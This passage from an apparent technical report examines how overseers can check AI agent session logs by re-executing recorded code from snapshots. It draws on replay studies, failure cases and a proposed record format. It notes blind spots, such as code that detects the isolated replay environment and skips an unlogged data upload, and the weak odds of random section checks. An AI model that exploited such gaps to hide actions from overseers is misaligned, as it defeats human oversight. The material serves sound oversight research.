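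The snapshots hadn't saved the position in the sequence of random numbers. If the original run had already used 12 numbers, it would continue with the thirteenth, while every restored copy would start again with the first. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 cases matched the original run. The final grades were the same throughout, so checking them would not have revealed the fault.

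### Re-executing from a saved start

A stronger test compares the log with evidence that didn't come from it. For a section of a session, an overseer would:

1. restore a snapshot from the start of the section in an isolated environment
2. run the recorded code in its original order, supplying the recorded replies from outside
3. compare the resulting variables, files and databases with a snapshot from the end of the original section

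The second snapshot has to come from the live environment. ActiveGraph calculates its state from the log, so using that state would make the comparison circular.

This test can also catch an action that leaves no mark on the snapshots. In the earlier example, a script uploaded a customer table and deleted its temporary copy, so the files looked the same before and after. If the overseer reruns the script behind a proxy with no network access, the proxy will receive an upload request that isn't in the log. But code that can detect the isolated environment could skip the upload.

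The overseer can replay a session without running the model again, because the transcript contains the code the model wrote. Asking the model for new code would add differences unrelated to hidden state. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 answers to one prompt included 80 different texts, even though the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was zero. The company traced the variation to how the server grouped requests, and a different method of computation removed it.

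Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed sessions by teams of agents from the beginning, and the same failure came back 68% of the time. Playing back the steps before the failure and running the rest live raised this to 81%. SymTrace reproduced the recorded part exactly every time, but the live part could still change. In one case, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original session but failed in the new run because of too many requests.

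Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, come closest to testing the stronger method on agents. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed sessions of a GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and compared the printed output, the changes to the apps' databases and the automatic grader's result. One condition used the session's declared settings, and the other also reset the random-number generator before every action. The table shows how many sessions matched.

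| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each action |
|---|---|---|
| Output, databases and grade | 42 | 68 |
| Databases and grade | 66 | 70 |
| Grade only | 70 | 70 |

One session was too slow to finish, so its final state is unknown. With the declared settings, 25 sessions first failed because the printed text showed a different expiry time for a login token. When Liu and Lu let these sessions continue, 24 ended with the right databases and grade, so comparing the output had given a false alarm in those 24.

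In four other sessions, the output and grades matched but the databases didn't. The differences included password-reset codes and text messages in the phone app. An overseer who compared only output would have accepted all four sessions.

Comparing databases can also miss differences. In one session, the two ways of running the code gave matching output, databases and grades but left the random-number generator in different states. When Liu and Lu then requested the same password reset in both, the apps stored different codes. One version had also issued a new login token at each of 20 logins, while the other had issued the same token every time. After a program logged out with the latest token, the first token still worked in one version but not in the other.

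Liu and Lu didn't compare the Python variables, so their study provides little evidence about how often re-running the code would reveal a changed table or list in an interpreter.

### When the comparison fails

As in the studies of public notebooks, a mismatch isn't necessarily caused by hidden state. Random numbers, dates and new library versions can also change a result. Running the recorded code twice from the same starting state helps separate these causes.

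| The two new runs | Compared with the original snapshot | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Differ from each other | At least one doesn't match | Random numbers, the clock or the timing of threads |
| Agree with each other | Neither matches | An unrecorded change, or an input that was wrong in both runs |
| Agree with each other | Both match | No difference in anything that the test compared |

The middle row is the hardest to interpret. In the bolt example, both new runs would give 50 and the snapshot 60, because of the colleague's edit. A newer library version or a random number generator that restarts from the same seed could also produce the same wrong answer twice. The overseer has to rule out these causes before concluding that someone or something changed the state. An unrecorded change is still possible when the two runs disagree, since a session can have both problems.

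Saving the random numbers, times and library versions is better than normalising the results afterwards, because normalising can hide the change the overseer is looking for.

The comparison can also go wrong. When Liu and Lu exported the databases after the grader had run, the number of matching sessions fell from 68 to 58 because the export program had started reading from the wrong databases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that AppWorld could ignore restored files and keep using a copy in memory without giving an error. They noticed only because they checked whether the restored state was identical to the saved one.

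### Actions on outside services

Running recorded code against live services repeats its emails and payments, as a careless retry does, and can also do new damage. If the billing example's loop runs again, customers who have fallen behind since the first run also get a reminder. A repeated deletion may remove records added since the first one.

When NovaFabric can't answer a call from the record, it therefore classifies the call by what the call might change. Calls that only read data need one form of permission, and calls that write data or have effects outside the system need others. By default, NovaFabric blocks calls that it can't classify. This classification depends on someone labelling each tool correctly.

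Recorded replies avoid the damage, but the replay no longer tests the service itself. If the log contains "refund accepted" for a refund that later failed inside the bank, playback will return "refund accepted" every time. The log also has no replies to requests the original agent never made, and a corrected program may soon make one. Some timing is lost as well, because Chronicle saves a streamed response only in its final form and doesn't support parallel tool calls.

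A simulated service, such as AppWorld's apps, can answer new requests and change its own data. An overseer can safely run a deletion there and see which rows disappear. The result depends on how closely the simulation follows the real service and whether it started with the same data. The overseer still needs the bank's records to find out whether the bank paid the refund.

### A record that supports re-execution

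The evidence so far suggests a record with eight parts. Researchers have tested most of them in some form, but apparently not all eight together, and some of the design is based on inference.

| Part of the record | What to save | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Files, library versions, variables and the position in any random sequence | Tested in part: Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed the effect of omitting the random position |
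| Exact code | Every block in the order it ran, including the text of any script that it started | Tested: Liu and Lu re-executed recorded code. Including the scripts is an inference |
| Complete outputs | Everything the code printed, even if the model received a shortened version | Inferred: no test has measured how much the full output helps an overseer |
| Outside inputs | Every reply from a model, tool or website, with its request, position and time | Tested: Mudasiru, Chawla and Koul, and Luan and colleagues played back such replies |
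| Inner actions | One entry with an identifier for each tool call inside a block | Tested: these entries made Theodoro's estimates of missing actions more reliable |
| Restarts and timeouts | The identifier of the kernel or container beside each action, and how far any interrupted code got | Inferred: the identifiers exist, but nobody has measured how many errors they prevent |
| State differences | A short report after each action on which variables and files changed | Tested in part: Kishu detects changed variables in notebooks. Its use in agent transcripts is an inference |
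| Periodic re-execution | The result of running sections again and comparing them with snapshots | Tested in part: Liu and Lu did this for whole sessions and databases. Doing it at intervals, with variables, is an inference |

Khatchadourian's records show why logs need to preserve tool results as well as the order of tool calls. For cases in which the decision varied, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool results, so Khatchadourian could compare the order of the calls but couldn't check whether the evidence supported each decision.

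A harness could support periodic re-execution by taking a full snapshot every 20 actions. This would divide a session of 1,000 actions into 50 sections, and a separate computer could check any of them without calling the model. If a section fails, the reports on state differences would help the overseer find the first action that went wrong.

Checking only some sections costs less, but it works poorly for rare events. Suppose that the overseer checks 10 of the 50 at random, and that the check always catches an unrecorded change in the section where it happened. If only one section contains such a change, the chance of finding it is 20%. If five do, the chance of finding at least one is

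$$1 - \frac{\binom{45}{10}}{\binom{50}{10}} \approx 69\%.$$

Replaying later sections won't reveal a change that the overseer missed. If the colleague changes the price of a bolt to 0.12 in section 3, the snapshot at the start of section 4 already contains the new price. The replay of section 4 starts from that price, reaches the same state as the original session and passes.
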